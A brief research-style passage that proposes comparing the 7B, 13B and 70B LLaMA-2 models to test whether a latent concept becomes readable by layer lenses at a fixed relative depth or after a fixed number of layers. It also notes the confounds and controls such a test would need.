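LLaMA-2 allows a direct test, since Meta trained its 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions as one family, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Suppose an unspoken concept first becomes readable at layer 12 of the smallest model. If concepts become readable at a fixed relative depth, this one should appear near layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model and layer 30 of the largest. If they become readable after a fixed number of layers, it should appear near layer 12 in all three. The comparison would not isolate depth, because the two larger models are also wider and the largest shares keys and values between heads. It would need many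 prompts, one threshold for calling a word readable, and lenses fitted on the same text. Repeating it with lenses that target a layer nearer than the output would show whether the concept really appears later in the 80-layer model or the original lens just loses more information over the longer distance.
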